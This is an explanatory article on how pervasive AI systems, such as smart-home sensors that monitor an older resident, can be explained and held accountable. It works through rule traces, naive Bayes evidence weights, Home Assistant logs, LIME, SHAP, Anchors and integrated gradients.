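# Explaining pervasive AI systems: methods, evidence and limits for accountability

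## Pervasive AI systems and what it means to explain one

A pervasive AI system senses people or places through devices in everyday surroundings, infers what is happening there and acts on the inference, often without being asked. Examples include fall detectors for older people, fitness watches and self-balancing electricity grids. The field that builds these systems is called pervasive or ubiquitous computing. It dates from the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Mark Weiser wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". In *The Lifespan of Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes*, Hiremath and Plötz (2023) still treat this as the field's goal.

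Explaining a pervasive AI system means telling a person what it inferred, from what evidence, and why it acted as it did. Early systems ran on simple rules that people could read. *Advancing Model Explainability in Pervasive Computing* (Huang, 2024) describes how harder tasks then led researchers to adopt deep neural networks, which recognise far more but which nobody can read in the same way.

A pervasive AI system might monitor a flat where an older person lives alone, using motion sensors in the rooms and contact sensors on the front door and medicine cabinet, and send its conclusions by phone to a caregiver in another town. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) based its experiments on almost exactly this arrangement, and English councils already use it. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and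 colleagues, 2025) studied three local authorities that put motion, door, fridge and bed sensors in people's homes, many of them homes of people with dementia. One of the three authorities listed more than 600 active users.

### From sensor to action

In the home whose data Das and colleagues used, 28 motion sensors, three door sensors and two temperature sensors ran for 92 days. The raw logs from such sensors are terse. For example, the line "M024, 1, 03:38:28" means that motion sensor 24 switched on at 3.38 in the morning, and the next line records it switching off almost seven minutes later. Sensors like these write a line only when something changes, so a log can have many lines within a short period and then none for hours.

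Software then prepares the sensor data for a model. It carries each sensor's last value forward until the next change, converts numbers into categories (a reading of 121.4 from a distance sensor by the door becomes "door open") and tries to filter out readings caused by pets and visitors, which Hiremath and Plötz count as noise. Then it divides the stream into windows. *Dynamic Segmentation of Sensor Events for Real-Time Human Activity Recognition* uses 60 seconds as an example and notes that a long window can hold several activities, in which case the predominant one tends to determine the label. Das and colleagues used 30 one-minute steps, which gave them a grid of 30 rows and 33 columns for each activity.

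The model, a long short-term memory network (a neural network that processes a sequence step by step), assigned the grid a probability for each of ten activities, including sleeping, cooking and taking medicine. The most probable activity became the label. The model correctly identified 56% of the times someone took medicine and 38% of the meals. Those scores come from a single home in 2021, and a newer model may well do better, but its label would still be a guess.

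The last step is the action. Home automation commonly runs on trigger-condition-action rules. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes these as an event that triggers the rule, a condition that must be met, and a command. In the flat, one such rule might run at ten o'clock, check whether the log has a "take medicine" label from between six and nine, and message the caregiver if it does not. In newer systems, a language model can replace the rule. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, has them query devices, control them and create automations on request.

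Now suppose the message goes out at ten although the resident has taken her pills. The contact sensor on the cabinet may have had a flat battery. Wherton and colleagues heard about dead batteries, sensors that fell off walls and residents who unplugged the hub. In one county nobody could check battery levels remotely, so staff visited every six months. Perhaps the sensor worked, but the cabinet was open for twenty seconds in a half-hour window full of kitchen movement, and the model labelled the whole window as cooking. Or the model may have mislabelled a window in which the data were clear. Perhaps the label was right but the rule was too strict, because she slept in and took the pills at half past nine.

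More than one of these explanations can be correct for the same message. For example, "the battery was flat" and "the rule treats a silent sensor as a missed dose" may both be true, and they require different repairs.

Sometimes no single stage is at fault. Marghalani and colleagues describe an apartment with three sensible rules: a robot vacuum cleans on a schedule, movement in the entrance sets a "presence" flag, and the front door unlocks by day when the flag is set. The vacuum crosses the hall and trips the motion sensor, and the front door of an empty apartment unlocks. A complete explanation must include the whole chain, including the fact that a vacuum sets off motion sensors, which appears in no rule. When they gave a language model a map of such physical links in a test on 203 rules from 70 apartments, its score for spotting conflicts between rules rose from 0.59 to 0.79, where 1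 is perfect.

### Why a flat is harder to explain than a loan form

For comparison, *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) includes the case of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a better risk score. She filled in the form, knows what "income" means, and can point to a wrong entry.

The resident of the flat supplied the input by walking to the kitchen, not by filling anything in, and she has no copy of it to check. A copy wouldn't help her much, because sensor data is hard to read. Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, observe that people can inspect an image or a text directly, while sensor signals are noisy, correlated with one another and only loosely tied to the activities they record. Huang makes a similar point about experts, who can usually find the telling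 part of a picture but have no such intuition for a stretch of time series. An explanation therefore has to translate the signals into terms people can understand, and the translation can introduce errors.

The evidence is also scattered. Das and colleagues gave their model a grid of 990 cells, and a label may depend on only a few of them, recorded minutes apart in different rooms. One of their generated explanations for "leaving home" cites the front door standing open at 14:01, no movement in the living room 13 minutes later, and the front door open again a minute after that. None of these readings means much alone. Motion and door sensors also cannot identify who moved, a limit that *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* acknowledges for homes with visitors or several occupants. *XAI for U* (Gjoreski, Hassan and colleagues, 2024)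 lists time series, mixed kinds of data and chains of interconnected models among the problems that set the field apart.

Some people do not know that a system is present, so an explanation given only on request is of no use to them. A loan applicant, by contrast, at least knows that somebody is deciding. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of bystander: visitors, people who live in the home without controlling the devices, and uninvolved neighbours or passers-by. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, read the privacy policies of 20 video doorbell and camera products and found that the vendors that mention bystanders do so in disclaimers that shift responsibility to the device's owner. In the English study, one family had told a relative with dementia that the sensors were "alarms for the property",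 and home care workers were sometimes unaware of what the devices were for.

### Intelligibility and two meanings of accountability

The demand that such systems explain their behaviour predates their use of neural networks. Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), wrote about context-aware systems, which adapt their behaviour to a sensed or inferred situation such as place, activity or time. Their premise was that sensors miss much of what matters about a situation. A thermostat measures temperature but cannot detect that the room feels too hot to someone just back from a jog. Thermostats are still tolerable because people can see and change the setting. If the room is sweltering but the setting looks reasonable, the owner can work out that the air conditioner has broken.

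From this they derived a requirement they called intelligibility: a system that acts on its inferences must be able to show users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Under the design principles they added, designers should tell people what the system can do and how it currently interprets the situation, give feedback before and after an action, disclose who is doing what, and leave control with the user. How much control the user needs depends on how much doubt there is. When the system is very likely right, it need only offer an easy way to correct it; when there is real doubt, it should ask for confirmation; and when it has no basis for a guess, it should offer choices.

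They criticized a software architecture that separated applications from the components that sense and infer. An application that receives only a conclusion cannot explain how it was reached. For example, the caregiver's phone receives "Medicine not taken" without any information about the cabinet, the window or the battery.

Bellotti and Edwards also thought that systems built on elaborate machine interpretation were bound to fail. Councils now pay for such systems, so they were wrong about adoption. Their advice on handling doubt has lasted better. *SMH-Bench* instructs its agents to act when a request has only one sensible reading and to ask a clarifying question when it has several. It also instructs them to keep their internal reasoning out of the reply, which is hard to reconcile with intelligibility, though *SMH-Bench* is a benchmark, not a product.

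Bellotti and Edwards used "accountability" to mean that a system mediating between people should make those people answerable to one another. One of them had learned, while helping to evaluate a tracking system called PEPYS, that it had recorded her movements before she volunteered to use it. The sensors in the flat raise the same issue. A relative in the English study used them to see how long paid carers spent in the kitchen, and complained to their head office when the visits looked too short. Under Bellotti and Edwards's principle, the carers should be able to see that someone is monitoring them.

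That is reasonable to want, but it leaves out the vendor and the council, for whom a definition from the study of government is more useful. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single person. Consequences need not follow in every case, but if they are impossible, the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because publishing something does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

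Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition also applies to a company or a council, and "accountability" has this meaning from here on. Good explanations alone do not meet this demanding standard. The caregiver's app could give a good reason for every alert, but the vendor would not be accountable to her if it had no duty to provide those reasons and she had nobody to question and no way to trigger consequences. She may not even know whom to ask. Wherton and colleagues found that even a council with a dedicated monitoring team was unsure who had to act on what the sensors picked up.

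### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the missed dose the system reported to the caregiver this morning. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, which the council needs to understand when deciding whether to trust medicine alerts at all. Das and colleagues chose local methods for the home, reasoning that someone whose lights go out during a television programme wants to know why the system thought they were asleep, not how the entire model works.

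Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate procedure after the model is finished. In the flat, a second program might probe the neural network and report that the cabinet sensor had the most influence on its output. A model is interpretable by design when its own computation supplies the explanation. If the flat ran on a short list of rules, the caregiver could read the rule that produced the output. Kundu and colleagues report that post hoc methods dominate activity recognition because they work with the most accurate models, while built-in explanations tend to be more faithful.

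An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. If the network labelled the morning "cooking" because of the kitchen thermostat, a faithful explanation mentions the thermostat, even if that sounds odd. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person, as "the medicine cabinet stayed shut" would to the caregiver, whether or not the cabinet influenced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They suspect that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind, because people will act on them. They are also wary of claims that some models are interpretable by design, which they think must be tested like any other claim. People can't test such a claim by checking whether the explanation seems sensible, since anyone who could already see what the model had done would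 not need the explanation.

### Who asks, and what for

Tomsett and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They sort the people around a system by role, and these roles apply to the flat with a little adjustment.

| Who asks | Role in Tomsett and colleagues' scheme | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Decision-subject, whom the decision affects | Understanding what happened in her own home, and objecting to it |
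| Caregiver | Executor, who decides on the strength of the output | Judging whether to phone, visit or ignore the alert |
| Developer | Creator | Finding the stage that failed and repairing it |
| Operator, such as a monitoring service | Operator, who handles the system and passes on its output | Telling a fault from an emergency, and answering the caregiver |
| Investigator | Examiner | Reconstructing events after someone has come to harm |
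| Regulator | Examiner | Checking the system against the law, including any duty to explain |

One person can hold several roles, and those roles can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may not want applicants to understand its model too well, in case they learn to game it. In the English study, the conflict was over a grandmother who wandered. Her family felt that the sensor data made the danger look smaller than a practitioner had judged it, and that social care staff gave the data priority over everything else. The staff were looking for evidence to support an assessment, while the family needed to know what the sensors could have missed.

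## Explanations read directly from rules, decision trees and probability models

Some models are simple enough that a program can read an explanation directly from them. *Toolkit to Support Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (Lim and Dey, 2010) presents the Intelligibility Toolkit, a software library that does this systematically for four kinds of model common in context-aware applications at the time: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models. The developer supplies the model and the library generates the explanations.

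### Eight types of question

Lim and Dey sorted the things users might want to know into eight types.

| Type | Example from the flat | How a program answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What does the system go by? | List the sensors and other data the model uses |
| Outputs | What else could it have reported? | List the possible outputs |
| What | What is she doing now, according to the system? | Report the current output |
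| What if | What if the cabinet had opened at half past nine? | Run the model on invented readings |
| Why | Why did I get a message? | Find the conditions or evidence behind the output |
| Why not | Why did I get no message yesterday? | Find what was missing for the other output |
| How to | What would it take to trigger a message? | List the conditions that lead to that output |
| Certainty | How sure is it? | Report a probability, if the model has one |

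Most of these explanations need only a lookup or a single run of the model. "Why", "why not" and "how to" explanations take more work, and the method depends on the model.

### Rules and trees

Suppose the medicine rule in the flat is slightly more careful than before. At ten o'clock, if the resident is at home and either the log has no "take medicine" label from that morning or the cabinet sensor has been silent for a day, it messages the caregiver. The "either" inside the rule makes it awkward to explain, so a program first rewrites the rule as a list of alternatives, each a plain set of conditions joined by "and":

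- it is ten o'clock, she is at home, and the log has no "take medicine" label; or
- it is ten o'clock, she is at home, and the cabinet sensor has been silent for a day.

Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. To answer "why", the program checks each alternative against the readings and returns those whose conditions all hold. If the sensor's battery is flat, both alternatives may hold. The program should then return both to the caregiver, because only the one about the sensor sending no readings shows what needs repair.

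To answer a "why not" question, the program lists the unmet conditions in each alternative that could have produced the outcome. The caregiver got no message yesterday because the log had a "take medicine" label and the cabinet sensor had reported that morning. She needs both facts, because meeting the conditions of either alternative would have triggered the message. To answer a "how to" question, the program lists the alternatives.

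Rewriting a rule as a list of alternatives can make it long, because each extra either-or condition can double the list. A rule with five such conditions can expand into 32 alternatives. Lim and Dey's library therefore includes components that shorten an explanation before anyone sees it. However, a "why not" answer that keeps only the alternative closest to being met may omit the one the caregiver had in mind.

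Several rules can also apply to the same device. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, describe a lamp with two rules that turn it on, one after 5 p.m. and one after sunset. The 5 p.m. rule ran because it has higher priority. "The lamp is on because it is after five" is a correct answer to "why", but if someone deletes that rule, the other rule will still turn the lamp on after sunset.

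A decision tree can be explained in the same way. It applies a series of tests, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a label. The path taken answers "why". For example, the label was "take medicine" because the kitchen sensor was active, the cabinet opened and the time was before nine. Every condition on a path must hold, but any one path to a label is enough, so answering "why not" again means finding the failed tests on the paths to the other label.

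The path can include tests that made no difference. If a tree checks the time first, and an open cabinet leads to "take medicine" both before and after nine, the path still includes the time check, and the caregiver may reasonably conclude that the hour mattered.

### Following a chain of rules

One rule often triggers another. In *PervasiveCrystal*, Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues built a system that traces such chains and tried it in an interactive museum room. In their example, a visitor waves at a screen to start a film, and the lights go out. He opens a menu of recent events on a handheld guide and selects "Why did the lights go out?" The answer is that a film started, and that it started because a camera sensed motion.

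To build this answer, the program searches for a recently executed action that could have caused the event. It finds the rule behind that action, adds whatever triggered the rule to the chain, and then looks for what caused the trigger in the same way. To link causes to effects, it uses notes in which developers declare what each rule might cause. This makes the method practical for devices spread across a network, but errors or gaps in the notes carry over into the explanation. If two recent actions could both have turned off the lights, the notes alone are not enough to determine which one did.

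"Why not" questions are harder to trace because there is no event to start from. Vermeulen and colleagues handle the case where a rule was triggered but its condition was false, and the case where the rule was never triggered. Their program lists all possible causes, and they recommend asking about a limited period so that users don't get too many.

They also let users act on the answer. Bob can turn the lights back on from the same window, or play a film that failed to start. In a pilot study with an earlier version, all five volunteers found the causes of events in three tasks, but they thought the presentation could be better. Four of the five could program, so the result is weak evidence about caregivers.

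### Adding up evidence in a probability model

In a probability model, each reading makes an activity slightly more or less likely, and an explanation has to show by how much. There is no list of met and unmet conditions to report. The naive Bayes classifier treats the readings as independent of one another once the activity is known, so each reading's effect can be calculated directly from the model's formula.

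Take a model that decides whether the resident is sitting or standing, based on two readings, r1 and r2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of sitting given the readings is P(sitting) × P(r1, r2 | sitting), divided by P(r1, r2). The expression for standing has the same divisor, so dividing one by the other removes it. Independence then splits each joint probability into a product, which leaves the odds as a prior ratio multiplied by one likelihood ratio per reading. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

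log odds = log (P(sitting) / P(standing)) + log (P(r1 | sitting) / P(r1 | standing)) + log (P(r2 | sitting) / P(r2 | standing))

Each term is a weight of evidence. A positive weight favours sitting, a negative one favours standing, and zero means the reading made no difference.

Suppose the resident sits for 40% of the time and stands for 60%. The motion sensors have detected no movement for a minute, which happens in 60% of sitting minutes and 20% of standing ones, a ratio of 3. Her last movement was in the kitchen, which is true of 40% of sitting minutes and 50% of standing ones, a ratio of 0.8.

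| Evidence | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: 0.4 against 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| No movement for a minute | 3 | +1.10 |
| Last movement in the kitchen | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Total | 1.6 | +0.47 |

The odds are 1.6 to 1 in favour of sitting, which is a probability of 0.615 (1.6 / 2.6). This probability is also the answer to the certainty question. A caregiver doesn't need the logarithms and could instead be told, "Probably sitting, mainly because nothing has moved for a minute, although she was last in the kitchen." This explanation gives the evidence on both sides in order of importance.

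The answer to "Why not standing?" uses the same weights with the signs reversed. With ten activities instead of two, the user has to specify which other activity to compare, because the evidence that distinguishes sitting from standing may be useless for distinguishing sitting from sleeping.

The model adds up exactly these weights, so the explanation is faithful, but the model can still be wrong about the evidence. Suppose two motion sensors cover the same corner and both are quiet. Naive Bayes counts the quiet minute twice, which raises the odds to 4.8 and the probability to 0.83, although the second sensor adds no new information. The explanation would list two seemingly strong pieces of evidence for sitting, and a reader would have to know where the sensors are to spot the mistake.

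A hidden Markov model accounts for time by treating the activity in each minute as a hidden state that depends on the activity in the minute before and produces that minute's sensor readings. The log odds of one sequence of activities against another are then the sum of a term for the starting activity, a term for each change or continuation from one minute to the next, and a term for each reading in each minute.

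If the resident was certainly sitting a minute ago, and she stays seated from one minute to the next nine times out of ten, a transition ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 replaces the prior. The odds become 9 × 3 × 0.8, or 21.6, and the probability 0.956. The weight for having been seated a minute ago is 2.20, twice that of the quiet sensors. The accurate explanation is therefore "sitting, mainly because she was sitting before", and the caregiver may then ask how the system determined that she was sitting before.

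The number of terms also grows quickly. For the grid of 30 minutes and 33 sensors that Das and colleagues used in their home, a full explanation would have 990 terms for readings, 29 for transitions and one for the start, which is more than a caregiver will read. A program can add up the terms for each sensor, but then the caregiver learns that the kitchen mattered without learning when. Adding them up by minute loses the location instead.

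### Which answers helped people

Before writing the library, Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested whether such explanations help at all. *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009) reports two online experiments with 211 participants in total. Participants saw examples of a small system with three inputs, together with automatically generated explanations, and were then tested on how well they understood the system.

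In the second experiment, with 158 participants, those who saw "why" explanations answered 80.0% of questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for those who saw "why not" explanations and 61.7% for those who saw none. "What if" and "how to" explanations helped little, perhaps because someone who does not yet understand a system may not know which case is worth asking about, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

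The gap between "why" and "why not" is odd, because in a system with two possible outputs they are logically equivalent. Whatever explains why the output was *a* also explains why it was not *b*. A likely reason is that "why not" takes an extra mental step. To apply "not *b*, because the first input was not above five" to a new example, a reader has to turn it into "*a*, because the first input was five or less", and people lose track of negatives. The gap is under six percentage points, though, and more generally, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why these Explanations?* that user studies can measure whether an explanation works without making clear why it does.

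A system with three inputs also makes explanation look easier than it is. One "why" answer can cover much of its logic, so a participant who reads a few of them has seen nearly the whole model, which is not true of a caregiver who reads a few alerts from a flat with 33 sensors. The experiment could not show what people do when an input is false, or whether they would bother to ask for an explanation during a working day.

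"Why not" explanations also matter more in a home than one would expect from their score. Vermeulen and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which Lim and Dey recommended offering "why" explanations in every context-aware application and "why not" explanations for particular uses, including high-risk tasks. In a home, someone might need a "why not" explanation when an alert fails to arrive. "How to" explanations may be more useful to someone who wants to change a system than to someone taking a test on it. Trapp and colleagues asked 17 people to compare reasons with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome. Participants found the reasons easier to read but tended to prefer the counterfactuals when they wanted to fix something.

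### Rules in homes in 2025 and 2026

This way of explaining is still in everyday use because much home automation still runs on rules. Trapp and colleagues describe rules as a prevalent approach, and built their own explanation generator as an extension to SmartEx, an explanation engine that connects to Home Assistant, which is open-source software for running the devices in a home. Home Assistant now has much of what Lim and Dey proposed, though its developers call it troubleshooting.

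According to Home Assistant's *Testing automations*, the software records a trace every time a rule runs, showing what triggered the rule, whether each condition passed and what each action did. The trace covers "why" questions, and "why not" questions when a condition blocked the rule. Some triggers also leave a record marked "Did not trigger" when something relevant changed but the rule did not start. The rule editor shows whether each condition currently holds. Users can also explore "what if" questions by simulating a sensor change, but this starts every rule that reacts to the change, and those rules operate real devices.

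Until recently, finding out why a light had come on meant guessing which automation was responsible and working backwards through its trace (Frenck, 2026, *2026.9*). The July release added a cause beside entries in the activity log, such as a person's picture or the trigger of an automation (Frenck, 2026, *2026.7*). In September the developers added a window that shows the whole chain, from the person, schedule or state change that started it, through any automations, to the device that changed.

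Google's *Execution logs* describes records of the events that start an automation, the evaluation of its conditions and the actions it runs. These records are for people who write scripts, who can open them from the script editor on the web. Even experienced users can struggle with such records. In a Home Assistant forum thread, *Why7 did this automation not actually execute?*, a user complained that the trace graph showed "a red line to nowhere". The reason was in a separate timeline view.

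These tools provide little information about certainty, because a rule either runs or does not. The approach can still work when language models help write the rules. Frenck notes that many users already get help from AI in building automations. If the result is an ordinary rule, the software can trace it like any other.

### Where reading the model stops helping

The simplest limit on these explanations is the size of the model. A decision tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 endings. A "why" answer has up to ten conditions, and a "why not" answer may require choosing among hundreds of paths. Developers often combine many trees and take a vote of their outputs, which tends to improve accuracy but leaves no single path to show.

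Even a short explanation can be useless if it uses terms from signal processing. For example, a decision tree in a fitness watch may test how much of the wrist's movement falls between one and three cycles per second. Anyone can read that condition, but few wearers could tell whether their own movements met it.

In the flat, the plain wording of the "take medicine" label hides the same problem. The medicine rule uses this label, which comes from a neural network. If that network missed doses as often as the one Das and colleagues trained, and the resident took one dose each morning, the rule would send a false alert on 44% of the mornings when she took her pills. Each alert would accurately report that the log had no "take medicine" label, but the caregiver needs to know why the label was missing, and the rule contains no information about that.

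Faults in sensors and networks cause similar problems. When Bob returns to the museum screen and waves, the film doesn't play. He asks why, and the explanation is that the system sensed no motion. That is correct, but Bob did move. He has to find the unplugged camera cable himself, because the rules cover motion but not cables. The robot vacuum that unlocked a front door in the last section's example would be just as hard to identify as the cause, since a trace of the rules would end at "motion in the entrance".

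Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* lists many less dramatic failures. A rule triggered by a sensor changing from "off" to "on" will not start if the sensor loses its connection while "off" and comes back "on", because the recorded change is from "unavailable" to "on". If the medicine cabinet's sensor lost its connection while the door was shut and regained it while the door was open, a rule triggered by the door opening would not start. Frenck reports that newer triggers handle unavailable devices automatically, so users no longer have to think about them. But somebody has still decided how to interpret an unavailable sensor, and the caregiver may need to know what they decided.

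Home Assistant's trace may also record that an action ran when the device was offline and nothing changed, with the warning in a different log. When someone presses a physical button or uses the manufacturer's app, the activity window may show only that "no cause was recorded".

A power cut is worse. Suppose a rule waits an hour before messaging the caregiver, in case the resident is just late with her pills. If the power fails during that hour, the wait does not resume after the restart, so no message goes out. Home Assistant also loses any traces recorded since the previous restart, including the evidence that the rule had started.

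## Explaining one prediction of a learned model: feature scores, sufficient conditions and counterfactuals

The neural network that produces the "take medicine" label has no path or short list of weights to read, so post hoc methods mostly work by running it again on altered readings and comparing the outputs. If the probability of "take medicine" falls sharply without the cabinet's readings but barely changes without the hall's, the prediction depended more on the cabinet's readings.

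The methods differ in what they alter, what they replace it with and how they summarize the results. In the formulas below, x is the input and f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to one label. For the home that Das and colleagues used, x is the whole grid of 990 cells.

### LIME: a simple model around one input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. A developer first divides the input into parts that mean something to a person, such as the words of a text or, in the flat, one sensor's readings over five minutes. LIME switches off random selections of these parts, runs the model on each altered input, and gives more weight to the altered inputs that most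 resemble the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered input, z′ lists the parts of the original input still present in z, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. The weight of z is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input and σ is a width that the developer chooses.

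The output is a short list of parts with coefficients, such as "stove on, +0.4; movement in the kitchen, +0.2; movement in the bedroom, −0.1". Such lists can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the list included "Posting" and "Host", words from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the archive.

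Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. A list of image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. Sensor data has a similar problem with order. If a network recognises a dose from the cabinet opening before the tap runs, LIME can show that both events mattered but not that their order did. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear approximation fits it well. LIME can measure how poor the fit is, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that figure.

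Because LIME alters the input at random, two runs can also give different lists. Kundu and colleagues describe work on brain-wave recordings in which strongly correlated channels made LIME's explanations less stable. They also describe a study by Bijalwan and colleagues that used body-worn sensors to recognise activities such as walking and jogging, in which LIME consistently ranked time among the most influential inputs. If "time" there means the position in the recording, the network may have learned the order in which the volunteers did their exercises. LIME cannot confirm this, but its ranking gives a developer a reason to check.

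### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a prediction, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and the output it would give if no feature values were known.

Suppose a model gives "cooking" a probability of 0.1 when no sensor readings are known. With one reading known, the probability is 0.6 for the stove, 0.4 for kitchen motion and 0.2 for the fridge. With two, it is 0.8 for stove and motion, 0.65 for stove and fridge, and 0.45 for motion and fridge. With all three, it is 0.9. The method has to divide the total increase of 0.8 among the three sensors.

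Adding the sensors one at a time gives each a share, but the share depends on the order. The stove adds 0.5 if it comes first and only 0.4 if it follows kitchen motion, because motion has already made cooking more likely. A sensor's Shapley value is its average share over all the orders.

| Order in which the sensors become known | Stove adds | Motion adds | Fridge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove, motion, fridge | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
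| Stove, fridge, motion | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Motion, stove, fridge | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Motion, fridge, stove | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Fridge, stove, motion | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fridge, motion, stove | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.458 | 0.258 | 0.083 |

The averages add up to 0.8 before rounding. The general formula groups orders that give the same result. For feature i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

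where n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. For the stove this is 0.5/3 + 0.4/6 + 0.45/6 + 0.45/3, which is again 0.458.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on Shapley values. They proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only those using Shapley values combine three properties. The scores and the starting value sum to the model's output. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

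Three sensors have eight combinations. The 990 cells of the grid have about 10 to the power of 298, so a program has to sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with LIME's own procedure, fitting a weighted linear model to altered inputs, but it replaces LIME's distance-based weights. For a combination with s of n features known, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. Combinations with nearly everything or nearly nothing known get the largest weights. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not give Shapley values, so its scores lack at least one of the properties.

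The theorem determines how to divide the credit only once somebody has defined v(S). That definition has to specify how to fill in unknown features, because a neural network needs a number for every input feature. Two programs can both compute Shapley values correctly and still disagree because they fill in the missing values differently.

### Anchors: a condition that is almost always enough

A list of feature scores for one prediction doesn't show which other predictions the scores apply to. If a caregiver reads that kitchen movement counted towards "cooking" this evening, she may assume it always does. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a film review, "This movie is not bad", in which the word "not" has a positive influence. A reader who assumed the same of other reviews would be wrong.

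Their alternative is a rule that nearly guarantees the label. The rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" is an anchor for "positive" if the model still answers "positive" for almost all altered reviews that keep both words. The precision of a rule A is

prec(A) = probability that the model gives z the same label as x, over altered inputs z that satisfy A

and A is an anchor if this is at least a threshold, which they set at 0.95. Among the rules that qualify, they prefer the one with the largest coverage, meaning the share of all altered inputs to which it applies.

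The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Suppose that keeping "stove on at 17:45" preserves the label "cooking" in 88% of altered records, and that also keeping "movement by the hob" raises this to 96%. The search can stop there, since each further condition would make the rule apply to fewer cases. The program can only estimate these percentages, which measure the rule's precision, by running the model, so it accepts a rule when its precision is above the threshold with high probability. It reduces the number of runs needed by concentrating them on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them for reuse.

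An anchor can be clear evidence about a model's fairness. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" included being male, black and unmarried. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

The guarantee covers only the altered inputs the developer chose to generate. If those inputs come from the flat's own logs, few will have the stove on in an empty kitchen, so "stove on" may be a good anchor for "cooking". That rule could still fail when the resident leaves the stove on and goes to bed, which is when the caregiver most needs the right label.

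### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME, SHAP and Anchors only require running the model. A developer who has the network itself can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. But the gradient at the input is a poor explanation. For example, a model's only input might be the minutes of movement at the hob, with an output that rises from 0 to 1 during the first minute and then stays at 1. After two minutes the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it alone determines the output.

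Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up gradients along the way from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of zero minutes, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by two minutes gives the correct score of 1. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), so developers can use this to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the path were usually enough, which is far fewer runs than Shapley values need.

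Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, minutes of stove use and minutes of kitchen movement, when given one minute of stove use and three of movement. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to stove use, because it is the smaller number all along the path from zero. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero unless both numbers are above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same arithmetic and admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain principles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original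 uniqueness claims, and they prove four new versions.

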